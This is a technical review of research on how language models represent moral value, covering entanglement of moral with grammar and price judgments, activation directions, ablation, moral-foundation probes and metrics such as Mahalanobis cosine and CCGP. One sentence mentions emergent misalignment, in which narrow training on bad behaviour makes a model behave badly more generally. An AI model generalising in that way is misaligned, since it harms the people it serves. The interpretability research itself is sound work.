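Moral and grammatical ratings were significantly correlated in 11 of the 31 models, and moral and price ratings in 19. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no errors and which people rated 8.22. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water that, as printed in the paper, contains a small error.

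The large commercial models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant correlation on either set. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because entanglement strength barely correlated with parameter count (0.03 on the grammar set and −0.08 on the price set). GPT-OSS 20B showed no entanglement, while the much larger Qwen2.5 72B showed it on both sets. Models from the same family tended to be similar, so Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more than size.

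When the researchers told the affected models to reason step by step before rating, the correlation was no longer significant in any of the 11 models on the grammar set, and was still significant in only 4 of the 19 on the price set. Adding a definition of each kind of value helped less, especially on the grammar set, where 6 of the 11 models still showed the effect. So most of these models seem able to tell the kinds of value apart, but don't do so reliably when they answer at once.

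### Could the models be responding to sentiment?

Since descriptions of wrongs are mostly unpleasant, a model that entangled pleasantness with good grammar would give similar results. To test for this, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant, such as one about the first warm day after a long winter and another about a rat decomposing behind a cupboard. They varied the grammar and the prices as before.

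Pleasantness explains little of the grammar result. In the 11 affected models, its correlation with grammar ratings was between 0.04 and 0.29 and was significant only in Gemma 3 4B, while the correlation between moral value and grammar ratings was between 0.29 and 0.48. Still, all 11 correlations with pleasantness were positive, so it may contribute something.

Sentiment is more closely related to the price ratings. Pleasantness was significantly correlated with price ratings in 8 of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for moral value.

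The researchers also rewrote the original sets so that good deeds came with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones. Claude Opus 4.8, rather than people, rated the new sentences. By its ratings, the correlation between pleasantness and moral value was 1.00 in both original sets, but 0.57 in the new grammar set and 0.67 in the new price set. On the new sentences, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and 0.46 with its price ratings, after controlling for pleasantness.

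Cho and colleagues conclude that the entanglement reflects moral value rather than sentiment. That fits the grammar results, but it seems too strong for price, because pleasantness affects Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings even when no moral issue is involved. Those ratings may respond to several kinds of goodness.

The researchers also tested whether the models were just reacting to unusual text, since both crimes and grammatical errors are rare. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was still 0.49 after they controlled for perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model.

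### Projections at each layer

Ratings capture only a model's answers, so Cho and colleagues also looked at its activations. They computed each value's direction as the difference between two average activations, using 48 good and 48 bad deeds for moral value, pairs such as "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store" for grammar, and objects such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg for economic value. They then computed each test sentence's projection, or position, along each direction. This is a form of cross-decoding with continuous scores instead of two classes. They also confirmed that the value directions did not track the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

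Moral and grammatical projections were highly correlated in many models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75, at layer 21 of 28. The researchers infer that the directions lie very close together, but a correlation between projections exaggerates how close they are. In the overlapping case, without noise, a sentence's projection is m + 0.6g on the moral direction and 0.6m + g on the grammatical one. Both projections contain both values, so their correlation is

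2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.88

even though the cosine is only 0.6. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.75 requires a cosine of only 0.45. The peak may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer where the correlation was highest, and because the 68 sentences describe only 17 different actions.

The results for price are less stable. In early layers, moral and economic projections correlated at 0.25 to 0.37 in the three main models. In middle layers, the correlations became negative, reaching −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B, so sentences about good deeds lay towards the cheap end of the economic direction. Yet the same model rated the objects in those sentences as more expensive, so position along this direction at those layers doesn't alone determine its price ratings.

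When the researchers replaced brand names in the training objects with generic descriptions, the peak correlation in Gemma-2 9B rose from 0.15 to 0.95. The old and new economic directions had an average cosine of only 0.47 across models and layers. Moral and economic value overlap with either direction, but the size of the overlap depends heavily on how one defines economic value.

Cho and colleagues suspect that the commercial models also have entangled activations but correct for the entanglement later. They couldn't inspect those models, so they used embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector. In OpenAI's model, the sentences' moral and grammatical projections had a correlation of 0.80. But the grammatical projections correlated only 0.14 with human grammar ratings, compared with 0.68 with human moral ratings. The grammatical direction hardly measured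 grammar, so the 0.80 correlation is poor evidence that the model confuses grammar with morality.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Entanglement could arise when developers train a base model to predict text or when they later tune it to follow instructions. Cho and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models. In every version, moral projections correlated significantly with both grammatical and economic projections. Training a model to predict text therefore seems to be enough to produce entanglement.

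Tuning can change it a lot, though. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. In Mistral Small 24B, their correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar at layer 21 and by 1.31 for price at layer 18. Correlations that differ by more than 1 must have opposite signs. At layer 21, for example, good deeds lay towards the grammatical end in one version and towards the ungrammatical end in the other.

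The researchers think tuning may entangle concepts when it rewards different kinds of good answers in the same way. They also suspect a link with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally, but they haven't tested this yet.

### Why morality affects grammar more than the reverse

The entanglement is asymmetric. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, a sentence's moral value affected its grammatical projection, but its grammar had no significant effect on its moral projection. Grammar did affect the moral projection in three of the nine models (Gemma-2 9B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3 8B). Cho and colleagues suggest that developers may emphasize moral judgment more in training, but they are not certain of the cause.

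The four-case model suggests a simpler possibility, which Cho and colleagues do not discuss. The cosine between two directions is the same both ways, but its consequences are not if one concept moves the activations further than the other. Suppose that the moral direction a has length 3, the grammatical direction b has length 1, and their cosine is 0.3. Without noise or interaction, the projections are

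- on the grammatical direction: 0.9m + g
- on the moral direction: 3m + 0.3g

Morality then accounts for 0.81/1.81, or 45 percent, of the variance of the grammatical projection, while grammar accounts for 0.09/9.09, or 1 percent, of the variance of the moral projection. With only 68 sentences, a 1 percent effect would probably go unnoticed. The correlation between the two projections is 0.74, so even a modest cosine of 0.3 could produce a figure like the one for Qwen2.5 7B.

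Cross-decoding would be lopsided in the same way. With noise of 0.5 in every dimension, a probe along the moral direction would classify the grammar of morally neutral sentences with 73 percent accuracy, while a probe along the grammatical direction would classify moral value with 96 percent accuracy when grammar plays no part. This matches the simulations by van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, where transfer worked better towards the data with the stronger signal.

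Morality plausibly has the stronger signal in these sentences, because the moral acts range from rescuing a child to mass murder, while the grammatical errors are mostly wrong endings and missing words. Measuring how far the average activations move with each kind of value would test this explanation. Using milder moral examples would also test it, since the asymmetry should shrink if signal strength causes it. If the asymmetry persisted with equally strong signals, training would become a more likely explanation.

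### Reversing the moral direction

Correlated projections don't show that moral information affects the other ratings, so Cho and colleagues tested this by ablating the moral direction. They removed the part of each activation along that direction while the model ran. This had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they subtracted twice that part instead, which they call double ablation. Double ablation reverses a sentence's position along the direction, so a good deed ends up where a bad one would be.

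In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern. Ratings of animal size, temperature and wetness did not change. The improvements in grammar and price ratings are good evidence that moral information interferes with those judgments in these models.

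Double ablation, which reverses the moral direction, can help when ordinary ablation removes only part of moral value's influence on grammar ratings. Suppose that moral value adds k·m to a grammar rating, and that a share s of this influence passes through the ablated direction. Ordinary ablation leaves an influence of k(1 − s), and double ablation leaves k(1 − 2s). If s is one half, double ablation cancels the influence exactly. If s is one, it replaces the undeserved credit for good deeds with an equal penalty, so the ratings are no more accurate than before ablation. In this simple model, double ablation leaves a smaller influence than ordinary ablation whenever s is less than two thirds.

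The results suggest that moral information reaches the ratings by several routes, and that the measured direction accounts for only some of them. Cho and colleagues also mention redundancy as a possible reason ordinary ablation failed. If so, double ablation improves the ratings by making one route counteract the others, without making the model's concepts any less entangled.

The effects of ablation also seemed lopsided, as ablating the grammatical and economic directions disturbed moral ratings less than ablating the moral direction disturbed grammatical and price ratings. The comparison means little for price, since ablating the economic direction did not change even the price ratings, perhaps because they were so inaccurate to begin with. That ablation could therefore hardly have shown whether economic value affects moral judgment.

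## Measuring the overlap among moral directions

Cross-decoding detects overlap between two concepts through its effect on a probe. A researcher can also measure the overlap itself, by estimating a direction for each concept and computing the cosine of the angle between them. This works well for larger sets of concepts, such as the moral foundations, where the aim is to find out whether several kinds of wrong share a direction. (The parallelism score, which comes up in the next section, applies the same cosine to one concept's directions in different conditions.)

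In a 2,048-dimensional space, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.02 away from zero, so even a cosine of 0.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the cosine is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researcher estimates the directions, what the examples are compared with, and how many examples there are.

### Differences of means and probe weights

The simplest estimate of a direction is the difference between two average activations. The main alternative is to train a probe and use its weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a pattern, because it is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. It calls the probe's weights a filter, because they give the direction from which the concept is easiest to read.

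A probe's direction differs from the difference of means, d, because the probe's weights also reduce the effect of noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the relation between the two for logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. If the noise is Gaussian and the same in both classes, the weights point along Σ⁻¹d. Here Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The probe therefore gives less weight to dimensions in which sentences differ a lot for reasons other than their class.

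Unequal noise variance alone can change the cosine between two concepts. Suppose the difference of means is u + s₁ for care and u + s₂ for fairness, where u is the shared part and all three vectors are perpendicular with length 1. The cosine between the differences is 0.5. If the noise has twice as much variance along u as elsewhere, the probes' weights point along u/2 + s₁ and u/2 + s₂, and their cosine is 0.2. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how the concepts are arranged and the second measures how similar their best detectors are.

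Probe weights also tend to be less reproducible than differences of means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. The weights of the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another. For differences of means, the median was 0.99 in both models.

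### What to subtract, and how many examples to use

A direction depends as much on the contrast set, the sentences whose average the researcher subtracts, as on the examples of the concept. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated concepts with the same neutral sentences. If the concepts' averages, m₁ and m₂, and the neutral average, n, are all perpendicular to one another and equal in length, then the directions m₁ − n and m₂ − n have a cosine of 0.5. They overlap only because both contain −n. Giving each concept its own closely matched neutral sentences avoids this.

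Comparing each moral foundation with the others has the opposite effect. Let the average for foundation k be u + sₖ, where u is a moral component shared by all foundations. Subtracting the average of the other foundations removes u. With five foundations whose specific parts sₖ are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting directions have a cosine of −0.25, whether u is zero or a hundred times longer than the specific parts. Separation between these directions therefore does not rule out a common moral axis.

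Small samples make directions look more separate than they are. The errors in two independently estimated directions are nearly perpendicular, so they move the measured cosine towards zero. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, the measured cosine is about 0.64 times the true one. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance due to randomly chosen contrast examples falls in inverse proportion to their number. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that on most datasets the difference of means from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with the one from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine was above 0.95.

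### Six moral foundations in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* applies these methods to six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty (a later addition to the theory). The main model is OLMo-2 1B, a small base model. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences matched in length, structure and topic. The directions therefore separate moral from neutral content, not good acts from bad ones.

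The study distinguishes three possible results. If the model only detected that a text was about morality, the six directions would nearly coincide. If it treated the foundations as unrelated, the cosines would be near zero. The study calls the third possibility integration, in which the directions are distinct but share a component. To find out what cosine to expect without any moral content, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The results at layer 7 of 16 were:

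| Concepts | Contrast set | Mean cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Neutral twins for each foundation | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Neutral twins for each concept | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One set of 40 neutral statements for all | 0.53 |

The last row shows that a shared contrast set can make unrelated concepts overlap, by about as much as in the simple calculation above. The moral foundations did not share a contrast set, so their overlap needs another explanation. Their overlap was similar in two other models. The mean cosine ranged across layers from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B, a larger model, and from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE-1B-7B.

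The moral foundations overlap more than the non-moral concepts (0.26 versus 0.013), so the method doesn't produce this much overlap for every set of six concepts. But the comparison doesn't show that morality is what the foundations share. The foundations are all kinds of moral concern, while the non-moral concepts have little to do with one another. Six kinds of sport or six kinds of illness might overlap as much as the foundations do.

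The size of the overlap also depends on the estimator. At layer 0, the mean cosine was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences of means. The two estimates of the same foundation's direction had an average cosine of only about 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

### The missing control for emotion

Moral sentences usually describe more emotional situations than their neutral twins. A model that represented only emotional charge and what is specific to each foundation could therefore produce the same positive cosines. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and names the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral twins. The sentiment probe among the six non-moral ones can't replace it, because the other five concepts have no emotional component to share with sentiment.

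Pleasantness may explain part of the overlap among OLMo's moral directions, just as it explained only part of the entanglement that Cho and colleagues found. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that adding a narrator's emotion to a scenario, without changing the act, reversed up to 20 percent of models' yes-or-no moral judgments. Less capable models were more susceptible. To estimate how much of the overlap is emotional, we can measure the cosine between each moral direction and an emotional direction, then remove the emotional component and measure the overlap that remains.

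### How stable the directions are

With 32 pairs and 2,048 dimensions, many different sets of weights separate the training sentences perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson checked the directions by bootstrapping, retraining the probe 200 times on 32 pairs drawn at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed. The cosine between the new direction and the original averaged 0.74 to 0.83 in layers 0 to 5, and 0.79 to 0.85 in layers 6 to 15. Reblitz-Richardson counts a direction as stable above 0.8 and bases the main conclusions on the later layers.

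This threshold is not very demanding. Each new sample contains about 20 of the 32 original pairs, so the two directions come from largely the same data. For differences of means, the average cosine would be about 0.71 even if the activations were pure noise. Probe weights may behave somewhat differently, but directions with cosines around 0.82 could still have considerable error.

The directions are not pure noise. When Reblitz-Richardson applied them to longer stories about moral dilemmas, the moral text scored higher than its neutral counterpart in more than 95 percent of pairs for every foundation. But their exact angles are uncertain. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, a true overlap of 0.41 would be measured as 0.26.

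A stricter test used 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions from them in OLMo-2 7B by difference of means. The cosines between the six directions were again positive, averaging 0.62 at layer 8, compared with 0.41 for the original sentences. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the higher value to the small sample, but independent sampling errors would lower the cosines. A more likely cause is something the vignettes have in common, such as their format.

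At layer 12, the two sets' directions for the same foundation were only weakly aligned, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, less than the typical cosine between different foundations within either set. With only five vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise. The rest could come from differences in wording or in the kinds of acts presented as, say, violations of authority. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for hallucinations, where low cosines between datasets could reflect different kinds of error or artefacts of the datasets.

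### Counting dimensions and testing for groups

Reblitz-Richardson also measured the effective dimensionality of the six directions, meaning the number of principal components needed to explain 90 percent of their variance. (Principal components are perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the variance each explains.) The effective dimensionality was 5 at every layer of every model. This is the highest possible value, because the analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions. The six remainders then sum to zero, so each can be calculated from the other five, and they span at most five dimensions.

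Random directions also score 5, so the measure cannot distinguish integrated foundations from unrelated ones, as the study points out. The low cosines rule out a collapse into one direction, but a score of 5 does not, contrary to the study's claim. If all six directions had cosines of 0.99 with one another, subtracting their average would remove almost everything and leave six small remainders, spread evenly over five dimensions. Each component would explain 20 percent of the remaining variance, so it would still take five to reach 90 percent.

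Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people together. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson calculated how much higher the cosines were within these groups than between them, and compared that difference with the one from every other split of the foundations into two groups of three.

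There are ten such splits. Even if the predicted one fit best, the p-value would be 0.10, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-values in OLMo-2 1B were between 0.40 and 0.80, which is no evidence for the grouping but doesn't exclude a small effect. With eight foundations in two groups of four, there would be 35 splits and the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.03.

### How the overlap develops in training

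Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement on 37 versions of OLMo-2 1B saved early in its training. The cosines are averages over layers 6 to 15:

| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 from step 5,000 on |

The study concludes that the model learns the layout of moral concepts before it finishes learning to tell moral from neutral text. The evidence for this order is thin, because accuracy has also nearly levelled off by step 5,000, when the cosine peaks. Some of the cosine's early rise may also be an artefact. A probe with 73 percent accuracy gives a noisier direction than one with 97 percent, and noise lowers the cosine. The later decline from 0.34 to 0.29 is harder to explain by noise, because accuracy hardly changed. This decline suggests that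 the foundations slowly became more distinct.

### Dilemmas between two foundations

If a model has one direction for care and another for authority, its direction for a conflict between the two might be a combination of them. In one of the study's dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations, then calculated how much of each probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations.

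Averaged over all layers, the plane contained 9.1 percent of the direction's squared length. Planes of two unrelated foundations contained 3.9 percent, and a random plane would contain 0.1 percent. At layer 13, dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more similar than others, with a mean cosine of 0.273 compared with 0.196. The dilemma directions are therefore composed of the right foundations only to a small extent.

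The study interprets most of the remainder as a representation of moral conflict. It also suggests that the model represents the tension between the two foundations, not a verdict, because they contributed almost equally. Neither conclusion follows. The remainder also includes everything else that separates the dilemmas from their neutral twins, as well as estimation error, which is probably large with only 16 training pairs. The study lowered its stability threshold for these directions to 0.7, which is about what pure noise would give for differences of means. And since each direction is an average over many dilemmas, the two foundations would still contribute equally if the model favored care in half of them and authority in the other half.

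### Five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues studied the original five foundations in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used about 200 short scenarios per foundation and estimated directions by difference of means. Their main analysis used a similar number of scenarios about breaches of social convention as the contrast set. This is a stricter comparison than neutral text because it removes what moral wrongs share with other norm violations.

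They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For each foundation, they compared the posts' positions along its direction with those of non-moral posts, using a standardized Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one group's positions would have to move to match the other's, measured in within-group standard deviations.

In the base models, the distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of model and foundation, and was statistically significant in all of them. Authority was the most separable foundation, with a median distance of 0.39, and loyalty the least, with 0.24. The corresponding AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.56, even though the researchers chose the layer with the greatest separation for each combination. This is far from the near-perfect accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which were tested on new sentences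 from the same carefully matched set. The foundations are detectable in natural text, but calling them "highly separable", as Yu and colleagues do, seems too strong.

Instruction tuning increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models already separated the foundations from non-moral text, so Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning modifies moral structure that the models learn by predicting text.

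However, the main analysis can't support pluralism over the harm-based account, because posts about each foundation would score higher than non-moral posts even if all five directions were a single moral axis.

A second analysis contrasts the foundations with one another. It can show that a model distinguishes care from sanctity, for example, but it cannot show that the two lack a common axis, because the contrast subtracts anything they share. Comparing the five directions from the main analysis with one another would be more informative, although those directions share a contrast set, which could inflate their cosine similarities.

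Yu and colleagues checked whether the scenarios for the foundations were more negative than those for conventions. VADER, a program that scores sentiment using a word list and some rules, gave the convention scenarios an average of +0.01, the authority scenarios −0.19 and the loyalty scenarios +0.21. By this measure, the scenarios did not share a negative tone. But the loyalty scenarios are about betrayal, so their positive average suggests that the score reflects words such as "friend" or "team" rather than what happened. A language model could still represent all of these events as unpleasant.

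### Where the two studies agree

The studies used different models, sentences and measures but found much the same arrangement. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 of Yu and colleagues' models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. The same pair had the highest cosine of any in OLMo-2 1B at layers 7 and 15 (0.33 and 0.42). Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and in OLMo at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives the individual cosines. Neither study found the two groups that the theory predicts.

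The two studies can be read as agreeing that care and sanctity each stand apart from the other moral foundations, although their results on sanctity seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found sanctity isolated in 12 of their models, whereas Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protection. But the cosine between care and sanctity is below the average for all pairs at each of the three layers with published figures, for example 0.20 compared with 0.26 at layer 15. At layers 7 and 15, they are also the two foundations with the lowest average cosines to the rest. A clustering algorithm can group two such outliers because neither fits in another cluster.

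### Weighting the cosine by the data

A plain cosine treats all dimensions equally, but activations vary much more in some than in others. Suppose two probes have the weights s + r₁ and s + r₂, where s has length 1 and carries all the signal, while r₁ and r₂ are noise vectors of length 3, perpendicular to s and to each other. The cosine between the weights is only 0.1. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along s and 0.01 along r₁ and r₂, the noise barely affects the probes' scores, so the two probes are practically interchangeable.

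The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. For probes with weights w and v, it is

wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of all the test activations, including the differences between classes. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example, it is 0.999.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the Mahalanobis cosine to compare probes for different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variance in the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other, compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine. Most plain cosines were near zero, even for a pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied substantially in fewer than 200.

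Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found that the linear relationship between Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC also held, with an R² of at least 0.93, in two further models, at other layers, and for gender classification and general language tasks. They also explain why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the scores are Gaussian, the classes are equally large and the probe trained on the test domain separates its classes very well, then the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). When s is 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When s is 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92. The two curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the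 other gives nearly a straight line.

The close fit partly results from how the measure is calculated. When the probe trained on the test domain separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels, so correlating another probe's scores with those scores is much like measuring the other probe's performance. The calculation also requires labelled test data, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly, so it is mainly useful for comparing directions rather than forecasting performance in a new domain. The fit is also weaker for differences of means, for which R² fell to 0.79.

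This result is a reason not to read too much into a low cosine between moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's figure of 0.26 is a plain cosine between the weights of two probes, each trained on 64 sentences in a space of 2,048 dimensions. With so few sentences and so many dimensions, noise can hide most of the agreement between the probes. A care probe might therefore detect unfairness much better than a cosine of 0.26 suggests. The Mahalanobis cosine could show whether it does, but a reliable covariance matrix would require many more sentences.

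## Testing whether a probe works in conditions it was not trained on

To test whether a model represents a concept the same way when something else in the sentence changes, a researcher can train a probe for that concept while a second concept stays at a fixed value, then test the probe where the second concept has a different value. Shi's study didn't include this test. The angle between the directions for care and fairness doesn't show whether a probe for either concept would pass it. Vicidomini's truth direction failed a test of this kind because it ranked negated sentences backwards.

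### Cross-condition generalization

Bernardi and colleagues use a score called cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which is a probe's average accuracy in conditions that it never saw in training. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a dichotomy, which is a way of splitting the conditions into two groups. If the test sentences vary in moral value, grammar and emotional tone, there are eight conditions, and the split into morally good and morally bad puts four in each group.
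2. Leave out one or more conditions from each group.
3. Train a linear probe to tell the remaining conditions of one group from those of the other.
4. Measure its accuracy on the omitted conditions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every choice of omitted conditions, and average the results.

Bernardi and colleagues omit one condition from each group of four, so they average over 4 × 4 = 16 choices.

Ordinary held-out accuracy also uses new sentences, but every condition appears in both the training set and the test set. It therefore shows only that the probe works on new examples of familiar combinations. Cross-decoding trains a probe on one concept and tests it on another, so success suggests that the two concepts overlap. A high CCGP, by contrast, suggests that the code for one concept doesn't depend on the other.

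With only four conditions, some choices in step 2 don't test factorization. Suppose the training set contains good grammatical sentences and bad ungrammatical ones. Moral value and grammar are perfectly correlated in this set, so in the factorized case the probe points along a + b. The two omitted conditions both fall exactly on its boundary, and its accuracy on them is 50 percent even though the concepts are perfectly factorized. In a two-by-two design, the researcher should therefore average only over the two splits that hold grammar constant during training. With six of eight conditions, the training set contains enough combinations to separate the concepts.

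A CCGP above 0.5 can also arise by luck, because an omitted condition may lie on the correct side of the boundary by chance. Bernardi and colleagues estimate how often this happens by placing the conditions at random. They draw a new centre for each condition from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and rescale the centres to keep their overall spread. They put each condition's original cloud of points around its new centre, with the cloud's axes shuffled. They recalculate CCGP for many of these random arrangements, and count a variable as abstract if its real CCGP lies clearly outside the resulting range.

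Random centres suit this purpose better than shuffled labels. Shuffling removes all information about the conditions, so a score above the shuffled range might only mean that the activations contain some information about them. Random centres usually leave every dichotomy readable by an ordinary probe, but they remove the systematic relation that CCGP is meant to detect between conditions on the same side of the dichotomy.

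### The parallelism score

The parallelism score (PS) compares the directions themselves. In the four-case model, it is the cosine between a + c, the moral direction in grammatical sentences, and a − c, the moral direction in ungrammatical ones. If a and c are perpendicular, it equals

(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²)

PS falls from 1 to 0 as the length of the interaction c grows from zero to that of a, and becomes negative beyond that. With eight conditions, the researcher pairs each condition in one group with a condition in the other and subtracts their centres, which gives four directions. PS is the average of the six cosines between these directions, so computing it doesn't require a probe.

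The researcher has to decide which conditions to pair. Bernardi and colleagues try all 24 pairings and report the highest score, to avoid assuming that any one pairing is correct. They compare this score with scores from shuffled data, in which each trial gets a random condition label, separately for every neuron.

For value concepts, it seems better to fix the pairing in advance, because choosing the one with the highest score can mislead. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular to each other, a and c have length 3, and b has length 1. The moral directions in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are then perpendicular, and a probe trained on one kind of sentence does no better than guessing on the other. But if we pair good grammatical sentences with bad ungrammatical ones, and good ungrammatical sentences with bad grammatical ones, the differences point along a + b and a − b, which have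 a cosine of 0.8. The highest-scoring pairing would therefore make moral value look abstract. Taking the highest score can also hide a negative cosine, such as the one between Vicidomini's two truth directions.

### The four cases

The table gives both measures for the four cases. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for good and bad deeds in one grammatical condition, and its threshold is halfway between those averages. As before, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

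| Case | PS | Accuracy in the training condition | CCGP | AUROC in the new condition | CCGP after re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Distorted | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Unabstract | 0 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The unabstract case has the highest accuracy in the training condition and the lowest CCGP. Its interaction vector is as long as a, which moves good and bad deeds further apart in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but the directions that separate them in the two conditions are perpendicular. The distorted case loses much less accuracy when the probe is tested in the other condition. Its probe points along a + c, and good and bad ungrammatical sentences are 1.34 apart in that direction, compared with 2.24 for grammatical ones.

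In the overlapping case, CCGP is only 0.67 even though the two moral directions are parallel. Because a and b have a cosine of 0.6, correct grammar moves every sentence 0.6 towards the good end. Among grammatical sentences, good deeds are therefore centred at 1.6 and bad ones at −0.4, so a probe trained on these sentences has its threshold at 0.6. Bad grammar moves every sentence 0.6 the other way, which centres good deeds at 0.4 and bad ones at −1.6, both below the threshold. The probe still classifies nearly all the bad deeds correctly but only 34 percent of the good ones, which averages to 67 percent. A probe trained on ungrammatical sentences makes the reverse mistake and classifies most grammatical bad deeds as good.

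This is the failure on parallelograms that Bernardi and colleagues warn about. The probe's direction is fine, and only its threshold is wrong. AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is 0.998 for both the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences.

The researcher restores the probe's accuracy by re-centring, which means subtracting from each activation the average activation of all sentences with the same grammatical value. Good deeds are then centred at 1 and bad ones at −1 in both conditions, and the probe gets 98 percent right. Re-centring changes nothing in the distorted and unabstract cases, because the moral direction itself has rotated.

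Re-centring needs no moral labels for the new condition, but it assumes that good and bad deeds are equally common there. If 80 percent of the ungrammatical sentences describe good deeds, their average lies 0.6 too far towards the good end, and the re-centred probe misclassifies 21 percent of the good deeds.

It is therefore best to report both accuracy without re-centring and AUROC within the new condition. If only accuracy drops, the two concepts probably overlap, and if both measures drop, the concepts probably interact. A researcher who re-centres the activations and reports only the resulting accuracy can't tell overlapping concepts from factorized ones.

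As in cross-decoding, scores in the new condition also need a comparison with scores in the training condition. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* tests whether a decoder for the consonant in one position of a word also works in other positions. It reports the ratio

(AUROC in the new position − 0.5) / (AUROC in the trained position − 0.5)

which is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the decoder is guessing. For the distorted case this ratio is 0.94.

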